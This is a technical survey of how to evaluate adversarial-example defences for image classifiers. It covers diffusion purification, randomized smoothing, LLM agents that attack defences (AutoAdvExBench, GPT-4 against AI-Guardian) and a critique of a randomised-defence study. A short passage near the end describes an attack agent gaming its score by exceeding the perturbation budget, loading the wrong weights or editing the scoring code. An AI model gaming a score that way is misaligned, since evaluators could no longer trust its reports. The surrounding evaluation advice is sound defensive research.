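The ImageNet results also fell, but the size of the drop is less certain. Du and colleagues measured 22% for ResNet-50 and 34% for WideResNet-50-2, which are 19 and 10 points below the original claims. They tested only 100 images, so the second figure has a margin of error of about nine points, only slightly smaller than the drop itself.

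Purifiers built on other generative models have the same weakness. One nudges an image over 1,500 steps towards patterns that are likely under its model. Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth activation functions and measured 49.80% robust accuracy against an attack using BPDA, but 6.08% against one using exact gradients.

### Does purification remove the attack?

Lucas and colleagues argued that most of DiffPure's robustness came from cleaning the input rather than from randomness. With one fixed noise pattern, the defence kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random original. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the original's 88%.

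*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It gave the attacker the defence's random values and found that purifiers mostly relied on randomness to evade attacks and could not remove the adversarial pattern. Its conclusion is more convincing because Lucas and colleagues used the designers' own attack code, and the 88% is about twice what later attacks left. Much of the 67% may therefore reflect poor gradients.

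In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) also dispute that purification returns an image to the range of natural pictures. They prove that a gradient-based attack on the full system in effect attacks the diffusion model, steering it to produce images that the classifier mislabels. They blame the high published scores on inaccurate gradients and tests that purified each adversarial image only once. The defence failed when they allowed for attackers submitting the same image more than once.

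### The cost of a proper test

An attack with 100 steps and 20 gradient samples per step has to purify each image 2,000 times. If each purification takes 100 denoising steps, the denoising network runs 200,000 times per image, not counting backward passes. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, and that attack still took two days on two A100 GPUs. For 64 images that were classified correctly at the start, the estimated worst-case accuracy after 100 attack steps was 14.1%.

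A tester can save time by separating the attack from the scoring. Du and colleagues store the finished adversarial images and purify them again as often as necessary. For the 1,500-step purifier, scoring an image this way took 27 seconds instead of 13 minutes.

Designers can also make a defence easier to test by keeping its computation short. *NADD* (2026) presents a purifier with 38 denoising steps, few enough for its designers to compute full gradients. They still use a surrogate process for rival defences that are too long for this.

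An attack that uses exact gradients still needs the usual checks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages that AI agents use to make decisions. Its attack uses exact gradients through the denoising, and rescoring the results with 32 new noise draws changed them by no more than 2.6 points. But when the researchers continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages, one purifier's accuracy fell another 15 points, so the original attack had stopped too early. At a perturbation limit of 128/255, which is enough to turn a page plain grey, accuracy was still 30% and 35% for the two purifiers checked. Unless guessing from a grey page would score as high, the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

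### Defences that optimise for each input

A defence may search for a cleaner version of each image or adjust part of the network until its output settles. Both methods make every classification slower, and an attack has to account for how the result depends on the original image.

Suppose a defence moves a colour value x halfway towards the value D(x) that a denoiser suggests:

new value = x + 0.5 · (D(x) − x)

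The slope of the new value is 0.5 + 0.5 · D′(x), where D′ is the slope of the denoiser. If D′ is −3, the true slope is −1. An attacker who treats D(x) as a constant gets 0.5, which has the wrong sign, so each attack step moves the value in the wrong direction.

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) warns that this mistake can make a defence look much more robust than it is. The paper's defence repeatedly moves an image towards a target that combines versions of the image denoised at several noise levels. To save computation, its code treats the target as constant during each update, but a proper attack has to account for the target's dependence on the image and follow the gradient through every update.

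Lee and Kim's tests show that the original scores can be misleading. SODEF adds layers designed to pull nearby inputs towards the same stable point. When attacks used the adjoint method, SODEF appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.69% to 57.76%. When they used full gradients, accuracy was 49.28%, so SODEF had made the network less robust. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which uses a second network to predict clean colour values, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% with full gradients.

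Extra optimisation can also help the attacker. GDMP guides its denoising so that the result stays similar to the incoming image.

| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Keeps colour values close | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Keeps visual structure close | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

BPDA made the three versions look equally robust. The better attack showed that guidance improved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness, probably because the adversarial pattern is part of the image that the guidance is meant to preserve.

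In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a range of these defences. None significantly improved on ordinary defences whose weights and inputs stay fixed, and some weakened the underlying network while making it slower. A test should therefore always include the underlying network without the defence. If the defended network is no more robust than the undefended one when each faces the strongest attack against it, the extra computation doesn't improve robustness.

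An attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating the search. If a defence replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, the attacker can look for adversarial examples among the model's own images, because a perfect search would leave those unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients* describes such examples for Defense-GAN, which defends handwritten-digit classifiers this way. Defense-GAN's actual search was imperfect and disrupted these examples, so the researchers switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

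### Randomised smoothing

Randomness can also make robustness provable. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to guarantee that no ℓ2 change below a certain size alters the smoothed classifier's answer.

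Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "panda". If p is above one half, the answer stays "panda" for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

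The formula comes from the worst possible network. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The probability of "panda" falls fastest if the network separates "panda" from other labels by a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. A shift of size r then lowers the probability from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With the same numbers, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. No other network with the same p can do worse, so the guarantee holds however complicated the real network is, and it doesn't depend on gradients.

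### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample. To keep the proof valid, the tester uses a small first sample to choose the label and a second, separate sample to calculate a lower limit for p. The table uses σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence.

| Copies labelled "panda" | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 520 of 1,000 | 0.47 | None: abstain |
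| 900 of 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

In the first row, "panda" won the vote, but its true probability might be below one half, so the system doesn't certify an answer. More samples bring the radius closer to its true value. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because other labels could still have a small probability of occurring.

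At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average. The guarantee also requires fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that if the defence reuses noise that the attacker knows, the attacker can optimise against those noisy copies and the proof no longer applies. In their experiments, this made almost no difference to PGD's success once the defence used about five copies, but those results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

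### Reporting certified accuracy beside attack results

Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that are classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. Abstentions count as failures. On ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy in a single step before classifying it. Diffusion models can therefore support a proof, even though DiffPure, which also uses one, had an unreliable empirical score.

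Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a report should give it beside the upper bound from attacks. Suppose a smoothed classifier has these results:

| Measure at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | 74% |
| Certified accuracy | 68% |

Its true robust accuracy on these images lies between 68% and 74%, barring a small chance of sampling error. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof or more samples could raise the lower bound.

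Both results must use the same images, norm, budget and noise level, and the attack must target the complete smoothed classifier. The norm matters most on ImageNet, where a change of 4/255 to each of the 150,528 colour values has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the certified budget of 0.5. The 71% certified accuracy is therefore not a lower bound for an ImageNet leaderboard score at 4/255.

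## Using AI agents to attack a defence

Adapting an attack to a defence takes an expert's time, so for most defences, only the designers ever try it. After breaking thirteen defences in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

That is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but a weaker one against a program that picks a different strategy for each defence. Techniques that other researchers had already published broke all thirteen defences, so a program could in principle search through combinations of those techniques.

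### Searching through known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program, called A³. It can vary the attack and its settings, the loss, and the network it attacks. For example, it can remove a layer that obstructs the gradient or replace that layer's gradient, as BPDA does. The program first finds the network change that helps a standard attack most, then searches for attacks:

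1. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images and keeps the best 16.
2. It tests those 16 on 200 images and keeps four, then tests the four on 400 images and keeps one.
3. It sets aside the images that this attack fools and repeats the search on the rest, until it has three attacks.

On ten of 24 defended models, A³ reduced robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained networks, their results differed by less than 0.1 points. The table compares A³ with attacks people designed for three of the other defences.

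| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on the model's confidence | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector based on noise and distance to other classes | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

A³ needed eight attacks instead of three to reach 26.87%. Yao and colleagues had deliberately removed the method people had used against k-winners-take-all, and the program found another that worked almost as well.

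Yao and colleagues accept that they automated only part of the work. Their program can use only the techniques on its list, and people still have to invent new ones. The 2020 claim therefore still holds, but only for inventing techniques.

### A language model as a programmer

A large language model, which generates text and computer code, is not limited to a list of techniques. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write all the code for an attack on the defence AI-Guardian. This defence covers certain pixels of each image with a secret pattern. Its network is trained to output shuffled labels for these images, and the system then reverses the shuffle. An attacker who discovers the covered pixels, the pattern and the shuffle can attack the system like any other.

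An attacker can easily find the covered pixels by changing one pixel at a time. If the output scores stay exactly the same, the defence was covering that pixel. This takes 785 queries for a 28 by 28 image of a digit. Further programs recovered the shuffle and the pattern, and robust accuracy fell from a claimed 98% to 8%.

The original evaluation had already failed the usual checks, because its reported attack success rate was below 30% even with a budget twice the full range of pixel values.

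GPT-4 wrote routine code quickly and almost without error, but Carlini supplied the ideas, and GPT-4 implemented even the bad ones. It never responded to an unclear instruction with a question, and it repeated mistakes that Carlini had already corrected. Carlini thought writing the attack by hand would have been faster.

### How AutoAdvExBench works

An AI agent is a language model that can also run code, read the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents could break defences on their own. They began with almost all of the 612,495 papers that researchers had uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years, and narrowed them down in stages:

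| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| A simple text classifier picks out work on adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o picks out likely defences | 1,652 |
| People keep defences that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
| People get the code to run | 46 |

Most of the code did not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations because some papers propose several defences and other researchers had reimplemented some defences.

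The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course on evaluating robustness. These come from the research literature too, but the course's creators rewrote them to be short and easy to analyse. Scoring them separately shows whether an agent that can break these simplified defences can also break defences in the code researchers release.

For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered copies of those images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It may use any method and any amount of computation.

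A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is 90%, the threshold is 45%. This rule is convenient for comparing agents, but it does not test the designers' claims. If they claimed 80% robust accuracy and an agent brings it down to 50%, the claim is false even though the defence does not count as broken under the benchmark's rule.

The rule also means that even a perfect agent would probably score below 100%. Some of the 51 implementations use adversarial training, and good adversarially trained networks keep more than half of their clean accuracy under every known attack.

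### Results on exercises and on research code

The first two rows of the table come from the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), and the last two come from the version published later that year. The Claude models are Anthropic's.

| Agent's model | Textbook-style defences broken | Research-code defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
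| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate. The first version's text counts six defences out of 51, which is nearer 12%, while a figure caption gives nine.

Results on the exercises were a poor predictor of results on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 differed by only one defence out of 24 (four percentage points) on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences.

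The agent in the first version worked in four steps, so its records show which step it got stuck on. These are the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 research implementations.

| Step | Defences that got this far |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a form that an attack can use | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack (FGSM) work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack (PGD) work | 11 |

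Half of the 40 failures happened at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Other failures came from the defences themselves. One defence had a step without a gradient, and the agent inserted a made-up one, the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction.

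Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to research code, where the weakness may be hidden among a thousand irrelevant lines. The choice of defences may also explain part of it, because a course that teaches people to break defences has good reason to choose breakable ones, whereas the research set includes adversarial training, which is harder to break.

The software around the model also made a large difference. When the researchers gave a model each defence's paper and code and asked for an attack, it broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts at each. Success rates rose once they split the work into the four steps and let the agent test each one.

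Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models might have seen them in training. But adding the attack paper to the agent's instructions barely improved its results, so remembering the attack probably didn't help much in 2025. Newer models may make better use of what they remember.

### Results are missing for the models of 2026

All these figures come from models that are several generations old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public table of logs, covers only GPT-4o, o1, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, one of which had advice from an o3 model. *Claudini* (2026), whose agents write new attacks on language models, still cites results from the benchmark's first version.

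Newer models are far better at the related task of turning flaws in ordinary software into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a step change over earlier models. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the model solved 157 such problems within a two-hour limit, with standard protections switched off. Much of what stopped the agents of 2025 was ordinary software work, so current agents would probably break well over 37% of the research defences, though no published figure confirms this.

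### Setting an agent to work on a new defence

The agent should get everything the threat model allows a white-box attacker: the complete code, the trained weights, and the exact claim with its norm and budget. The defence's paper matters less, since Carlini and colleagues found that including it did not help and sometimes made results worse. A collection of earlier attacks seems more useful, because agents in *Claudini* did much better when they had one.

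A tester can also remove obstacles unrelated to robustness by installing the old libraries and supplying a function that takes images and returns the defence's scores. Given the results on textbook-style code, it may also help to write a short, clean copy of the defence. The agent can develop its attack on the copy, as long as the final images also fool the original.

The tester should fix the model, the number of runs, the computing time and the cost before the first run, and report them. In early 2025 an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so repeating it was affordable. An agent that finds a defence's weakness in 30% of its runs has a 97% chance of finding it at least once in ten independent runs. Repetition helps much less if the agent lacks the necessary idea, because every run then fails for the same reason. The tester should count an image as defended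 only if every run's attack on it fails.

Nobody should accept a score that the agent computed itself. An agent with instructions to lower robust accuracy can do so by exceeding the perturbation budget, loading the wrong weights or changing the scoring code, and *Claudini* allowed for people to step in if an agent began to game its score. The agent should instead hand over the altered images. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, then checks that:

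- each image differs from its own original by no more than the claimed budget, and its colour values are valid
- the original defence, with its published weights, gives a wrong label
- any detector in the defence accepts the image
- a randomised defence fails on new runs, under the scoring rule in the threat model.

People need the same check, as the faulty first re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed.

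The tester should publish the logs of every run, including the failures, so that readers can see whether the agent tried a sensible attack on a working defence or used up its budget installing software. *AutoAdvExBench* has a public log for each defence and model, and Carlini printed the whole conversation with GPT-4, false starts included.

### What an agent's failure is worth

A break that passes the independent check is as good as one by a human expert, because the altered images prove that the defence failed. But it applies only to the version the agent attacked. Carlini and colleagues warn that some of their implementations may be simplified or have poor settings, so breaking a defence in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the original.

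An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence than a success. "Ensemble everything everywhere", one of the benchmark's 51 implementations, has a clean accuracy of 85.2%. The best agent in the first version only reduced its accuracy to 83.7%, while human researchers reduced it to about 11% on CIFAR-10.

An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence that the defence is sound when the agent breaks weak defences more often. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new defences are weak and 100 are sound. If the agent breaks 37% of the weak ones, it misses 567, so 667 defences survive and 85% of them are weak, only slightly less than the 90% before the attack. If it breaks 95% of the weak ones, only 145 defences survive and 31% of them are weak.

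A tester can estimate this success rate by giving the agent similar defences that are known to be weak and are written in equally messy code. Defences that people broke after the model's training ended are best, because the agent cannot have memorised the attacks that broke them. The tester can also run the agent's final attack through the planted-example test that Zimmermann and colleagues devised.

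## Measuring efficacy, quality, robustness and efficiency

Potdevin and colleagues define scores for efficacy, quality, robustness and efficiency in their study of randomised defences. The definitions are useful beyond that study, but one of them involves an implicit choice of attack that makes the study's main result unreliable.

### The four properties

Let h be an undefended classifier and h + d the same classifier with a defence d. S is a set of test images with their correct labels, and A_h(S) is the set of adversarial examples that an attack makes from S to fool h.

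Efficacy is accuracy on the adversarial images:

efficacy = (images in A_h(S) that h + d labels correctly) / (images in A_h(S))

Quality is accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy:

quality = (images in S that h + d labels correctly) / (images in S)

Robustness has a narrower meaning here than in most of the literature, so "installation robustness" is a clearer name. An installation is one copy of the defended classifier on one device, with its own random seed, the number that determines its random choices. The measure is

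R(q, n) = (images in A_h(S) that fool at least ⌊q · n⌋ of n installations) / (images in A_h(S))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so with q = 0.8 and n = 128, an image counts if it fools at least 102 installations. A low R is good. Potdevin and colleagues compare the property to address space layout randomisation, which places a program's parts at unpredictable positions in memory so that an attack written for one layout fails on another.

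Efficiency means that the defence adds only a constant amount of running time and memory. Ratios are more informative:

time ratio = (time per image for h + d) / (time per image for h)

The memory ratio has the same form.

Suppose a tester tries five images on four installations, and any wrong label counts as fooling the model.

| Image | Clean version: installations correct | Adversarial version: installations fooled |
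|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Quality is 19/20, or 95%, and efficacy is 12/20, or 60%. Images 1 and 2 each fool at least half of the installations, so R(0.5, 4) is 2/5, or 40%. Only image 1 fools all four, so R(1, 4) is 20%. If classifying an image takes 10 milliseconds without the defence and 12 with it, the time ratio is 1.2.

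### The VGG19 study

Potdevin and colleagues applied the scheme to VGG19 and four defences that need no retraining. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio had proposed two of them in 2014, under the names L1 (unrelated to the ℓ1 norm) and L\*. The other two, L+ and RPENN, were new.

| Defence | Random change | Setting for quality above 99% | Setting for quality above 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (L1) | Adds noise to each colour value | σ = 2.46 | σ = 4.09 |
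| Weight noise (L+) | Adds noise to each weight | σ = 0.000471 | σ = 0.000829 |
| Input and weight noise (L\*) | Adds noise to both, with the same σ | σ = 0.000471 | σ = 0.000829 |
| Noisy ensemble (RPENN) | Changes each weight in proportion to its size, in several copies that vote | 5% noise, 7 copies | 11% noise, 63 copies |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The stricter setting for input noise was about 2.5 on the colour scale from 0 to 255. L\* used the same σ for colours and weights, and a value small enough for the weights was far too small to affect the colours. L\* and L+ were therefore almost the same defence, and they performed similarly.

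The test used the 35,104 of 50,000 ImageNet validation images that VGG19 labelled correctly after resizing and cropping. Six attacks from the Foolbox library turned these into adversarial examples: FGSM, its repeated version BIM, DeepFool, L-BFGS, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, and a saliency map attack, which picks out the colour values that matter most. Almost every attempt succeeded. FGSM failed on four images and the saliency map attack on 596.

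To choose the settings, Potdevin and colleagues tried 50 noise levels for each of the first three defences and a grid of noise levels and ensemble sizes for the fourth. From the settings with quality above 99%, they picked the one with the highest efficacy against whichever attack the defence handled worst. They then repeated this with a 98% limit. They generally used 128 installations per defence to measure installation robustness.

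Input noise did best overall, although the researchers had expected weight noise and voting to help more. Large noisy ensembles had similar efficacy and quality but were slower and had worse installation robustness. L-BFGS was the hardest attack to withstand and BIM the easiest.

### An attack on the wrong network

The main problem with the efficacy formula is that it measures performance against a static attack. As the subscript in A_h(S) indicates, every adversarial example was designed to fool plain VGG19, using Foolbox's default settings, and the defence was applied only afterwards. The study's threat model assumes a much stronger attacker, who has white-box access and lacks only the random seeds. Carlini and colleagues warn that default settings are not enough even for the best attacks, because researchers tuned those settings on older defences.

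The formula also favours any change to the network. A_h(S) contains only images that fool h, so the undefended network always scores 0%. Replacing VGG19 with another ordinary network would probably raise the score too, because, as Fenaux and colleagues showed experimentally, adversarial examples often fail to transfer between networks.

The one-pixel panda classifier shows why noise does so well against a static attack. Its score is 3 · red − 2 · green + blue − 10, which is 14 for the original pixel. Input noise with σ = 2.46 gives this score a standard deviation of 2.46 × √(9 + 4 + 1), or about 9.2.

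| Attack | Score before noise | Chance that the answer is "panda" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 94% |
| Stops just past the boundary (2.4 steps) | −0.4 | 48% |
| Uses a full budget of 4 steps | −10 | 14% |

An attack on the undefended classifier does not need to go beyond 2.4 steps, and the noise then restores the right answer almost half the time. Several of the six attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, stop at the smallest change that works, but an attacker who knows about the noise would go further.

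Another warning sign is that BIM, which should be stronger than FGSM, was the easiest of the six attacks to withstand. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, found the same reversal with a different ImageNet network, MobileNet. They added random noise of up to a tenth of the colour range to each colour value and tested this defence with 100 static adversarial examples per attack.

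| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with input noise |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1% | 34.7% |
| BIM | 0% | 56.3% |
| DeepFool | 11% | 68.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, aimed at the next class | 10% | 79.1% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 2.8% | 67.8% |
| None (200 clean images) | 69.7% | 64% |

BIM is slightly stronger than FGSM on the undefended network but much weaker once there is noise. Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy, which could not happen if both scores used the same images and the attack worked.

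### What happens when the attack includes the noise

Sharad and colleagues then attacked the complete defences on 100 ImageNet images, giving each image a random target label. The attacks defeated plain input noise and two other randomised defences, but noise did make them harder. With noise of up to a tenth of the colour range, the attack needed about 35 steps to raise the target label's probability to 0.6, and with twice as much noise, about 100. It also had to change the image more. Sharad and colleagues suggest that noise could therefore help where an attacker has little time or can make only tiny changes. The extra steps matter little if the threat model does not limit computing power, but the need for larger changes could matter if it allows only small ones.

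Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested a defence that added noise of random type and strength, with a fixed budget of 8/255, and took the majority vote of 500 predictions. Targeted PGD succeeded on nearly 100% of ImageNet images, both with 100 steps of one gradient each and with ten steps that each averaged ten gradients. When the attack included the defence, the randomness was too weak to disrupt even ordinary PGD.

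When the noise was much stronger, an attack with 100 steps and ten gradients per step succeeded in only 40.3% of targeted attempts. The noise had a standard deviation of half the colour range, about 50 times the 2.46 colour levels in the VGG19 study, and the network was trained on noisy images. This noise is part of randomised smoothing, a defence backed by a proof. Gao and colleagues point out that a random change can't protect a network that gives the same answer with and without it. Requiring quality above 99% therefore favours noise that barely affects the network's answers.

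Other defences that randomly change the input have failed in the same way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested a group of image transformations. Their designers had reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest ones, but attacks that included the transformations reduced this to 0%. After re-testing thirteen later defences, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for using it.

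None of these experiments used VGG19 with the settings from 2019, so they don't supply a corrected score for that study, but they make its high efficacy figures very doubtful. The ranking is doubtful too, because an adaptive attack might reduce the efficacy of input noise more than that of weight noise, or the reverse.

### The corrected formula

A fair version of efficacy makes three changes:

efficacy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over attacks a of Pr[(h + d)(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

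Here N is the number of images in S, and a(xᵢ) is the altered image that attack a produces within the budget. The attack targets h + d and has access to everything except the seed. Pr is the probability over new random seeds.

First, the attacker targets the defended model. The attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over noisy copies of the image if the defence adds noise to the input, or over noisy copies of the network if it adds noise to the weights. An ensemble's majority vote has no useful gradient, so the attacker can average the copies' logits during the search and score the result with the real vote.

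Second, this formula divides by all N images, including those on which an attack failed. The original formula leaves those images out, so a defence would get no credit for stopping an attack completely. Third, this formula uses the worst case for each image, whereas the 2019 study scored each attack separately and used the lowest of the six averages to choose settings.

The study also set no perturbation budget, so its efficacy figures don't refer to any particular ε. The corrected formula needs one.

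Suppose the tester in the earlier example repeats the test with an adaptive attack, and the five images now fool 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1 of the four installations.

| Score | Attack on h | Attack on h + d |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 60% | 25% |
| R(0.5, 4) | 40% | 80% |
| R(1, 4) | 20% | 40% |
| Quality | 95% | 95% |
| Time ratio | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Quality and efficiency don't depend on the attack, but efficacy and installation robustness both do.

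An adaptive test need not require more computation than the original study. Attacking 1,000 images with 100 steps and ten gradients per step takes a million gradients, equivalent to about 28 for each of the 35,104 images in the original study. The margin of error would be about three percentage points, which is small compared with the drops that adaptive attacks have caused.

### The images used for choosing and scoring

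The study describes no separate set of images for choosing settings, so it appears to have chosen and scored them on the same images. This favours settings that happened to suit those images. With 35,104 images, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is only about half a percentage point, so picking the best of 50 settings probably inflated the score by less than one point.

Using the same six attacks to choose the noise level and to test the defence is a more serious problem. The chosen level is the one that best undoes those particular examples, and another attack might need a different level. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing the settings on one part of the data, fixing them, and then designing a new attack for the finished defence and scoring it on the remaining images.

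Keeping only images that VGG19 labelled correctly also changes what quality means. VGG19 got 35,104 of 50,000 images right, so 100% quality in the study corresponds to 70.2% accuracy on the full set. A quality of 99% therefore corresponds to about 69.5% clean accuracy on the full set, plus any errors that the noise happens to correct. The restricted score shows clearly how often the defence causes errors on clean images that VGG19 had labelled correctly, but readers also need the full clean accuracy to compare the defended model with other models.

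### Measuring efficiency

Potdevin and colleagues argued that all four defences are efficient because each adds a constant overhead, though they said they had not measured this in detail. Constant overhead is too weak a requirement, because an ensemble of 63 copies of a network meets it despite running the network 63 times for each image.

Input noise needs 150,528 random numbers per image, and generating them is trivial compared with running VGG19. Weight noise needs roughly 144 million, one for each of the network's weights, every time the defence draws new noise. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the network takes about 0.6 GB, so holding 63 copies in memory at once would take about 36 GB. The study's code created the copies one after another, which saves memory but takes longer.

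The report should give the median time per image and the peak memory, with and without the defence, on the same named hardware and with the same batch size. The time should include drawing random numbers and creating copies. A tester can make these measurements in an afternoon.

### What installation robustness adds

R is closely related to efficacy. For each adversarial image, let p be the share of all possible installations that it fools. If any wrong label counts, efficacy is 1 minus the average of p. With many installations, R(q, n) approaches the share of images whose p is at least q. Averaging R over all values of q then gives the average of p, which is 1 minus efficacy. In the first example, R is 60%, 40%, 40% and 20% for thresholds of one, two, three and four installations. The average is 40%, which equals 1 minus the efficacy of 60%.

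R therefore adds information about how the failures are spread. Suppose two defences both have 50% efficacy. With the first, every adversarial image fools half of the installations. With the second, half of the images fool every installation and the rest fool none. If there are many installations, R at q = 0.8 is close to 0% for the first defence and 50% for the second.

Potdevin and colleagues found that fewer images fooled most or all of the installations as n grew, and took this as a sign that randomness helps. At q = 1, much of the decline comes from requiring an image to fool every installation. An image that fools 90% of installations has an 81% chance of fooling two out of two, but only about one chance in 700,000 of fooling 128 out of 128. The formula also rounds down, which adds to the decline. At q = 0.99, an image has to fool only one of two installations but 126 of 128, so the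 test becomes stricter as n grows. Rounding up would avoid this.

The original formula also counts an installation as fooled only if it gives the wrong label the attacker intended. The six attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label should count.

Potdevin and colleagues noticed that R did not always approach zero, and suspected that the randomness barely affects some adversarial images. Their attacks had produced such images without being designed to, whereas an attack that averages over random seeds searches for them directly.

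### Which defences it suits

Efficacy and quality apply to any classifier defence, and so does efficiency once someone measures it. Installation robustness is useful only when copies of a defence differ and an attacker wants to fool many of them with the same input.

| Use of randomness | What R measures |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing new, since all copies fail together |
| New random values for every image | Repeated tries on one device as much as tries on many |
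| A vote over many random draws | Very little, since the copies nearly always agree |
| Fixed secret values on each device | How far one adversarial example spreads |
| A separately trained network on each device | How far one adversarial example spreads |

As the study describes them, all four defences draw new random values each time they process an image. Sending an image to 128 installations is then equivalent to sending it to one installation 128 times, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

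Voting makes the copies more alike. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats a randomised defence as the average of its outputs over all random choices, and this average is the same on every device. If an adversarial image fools 60% of single noisy networks, it fools about 95% of installations that each vote among 63 such networks, so R at q = 0.8 rises from almost 0% to almost 100%. This may be why the large ensembles had worse installation robustness than input noise.

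Fixed differences between devices match the idea better. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) describes a pool of separately trained networks and assumes the attacker knows only one of them. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) applies the idea to whole groups of users. Such a defence could limit the damage from a picture designed to get past everyone's content filter. It protects the owner of a stolen phone much less if the thief can extract that phone's network and attack it directly.

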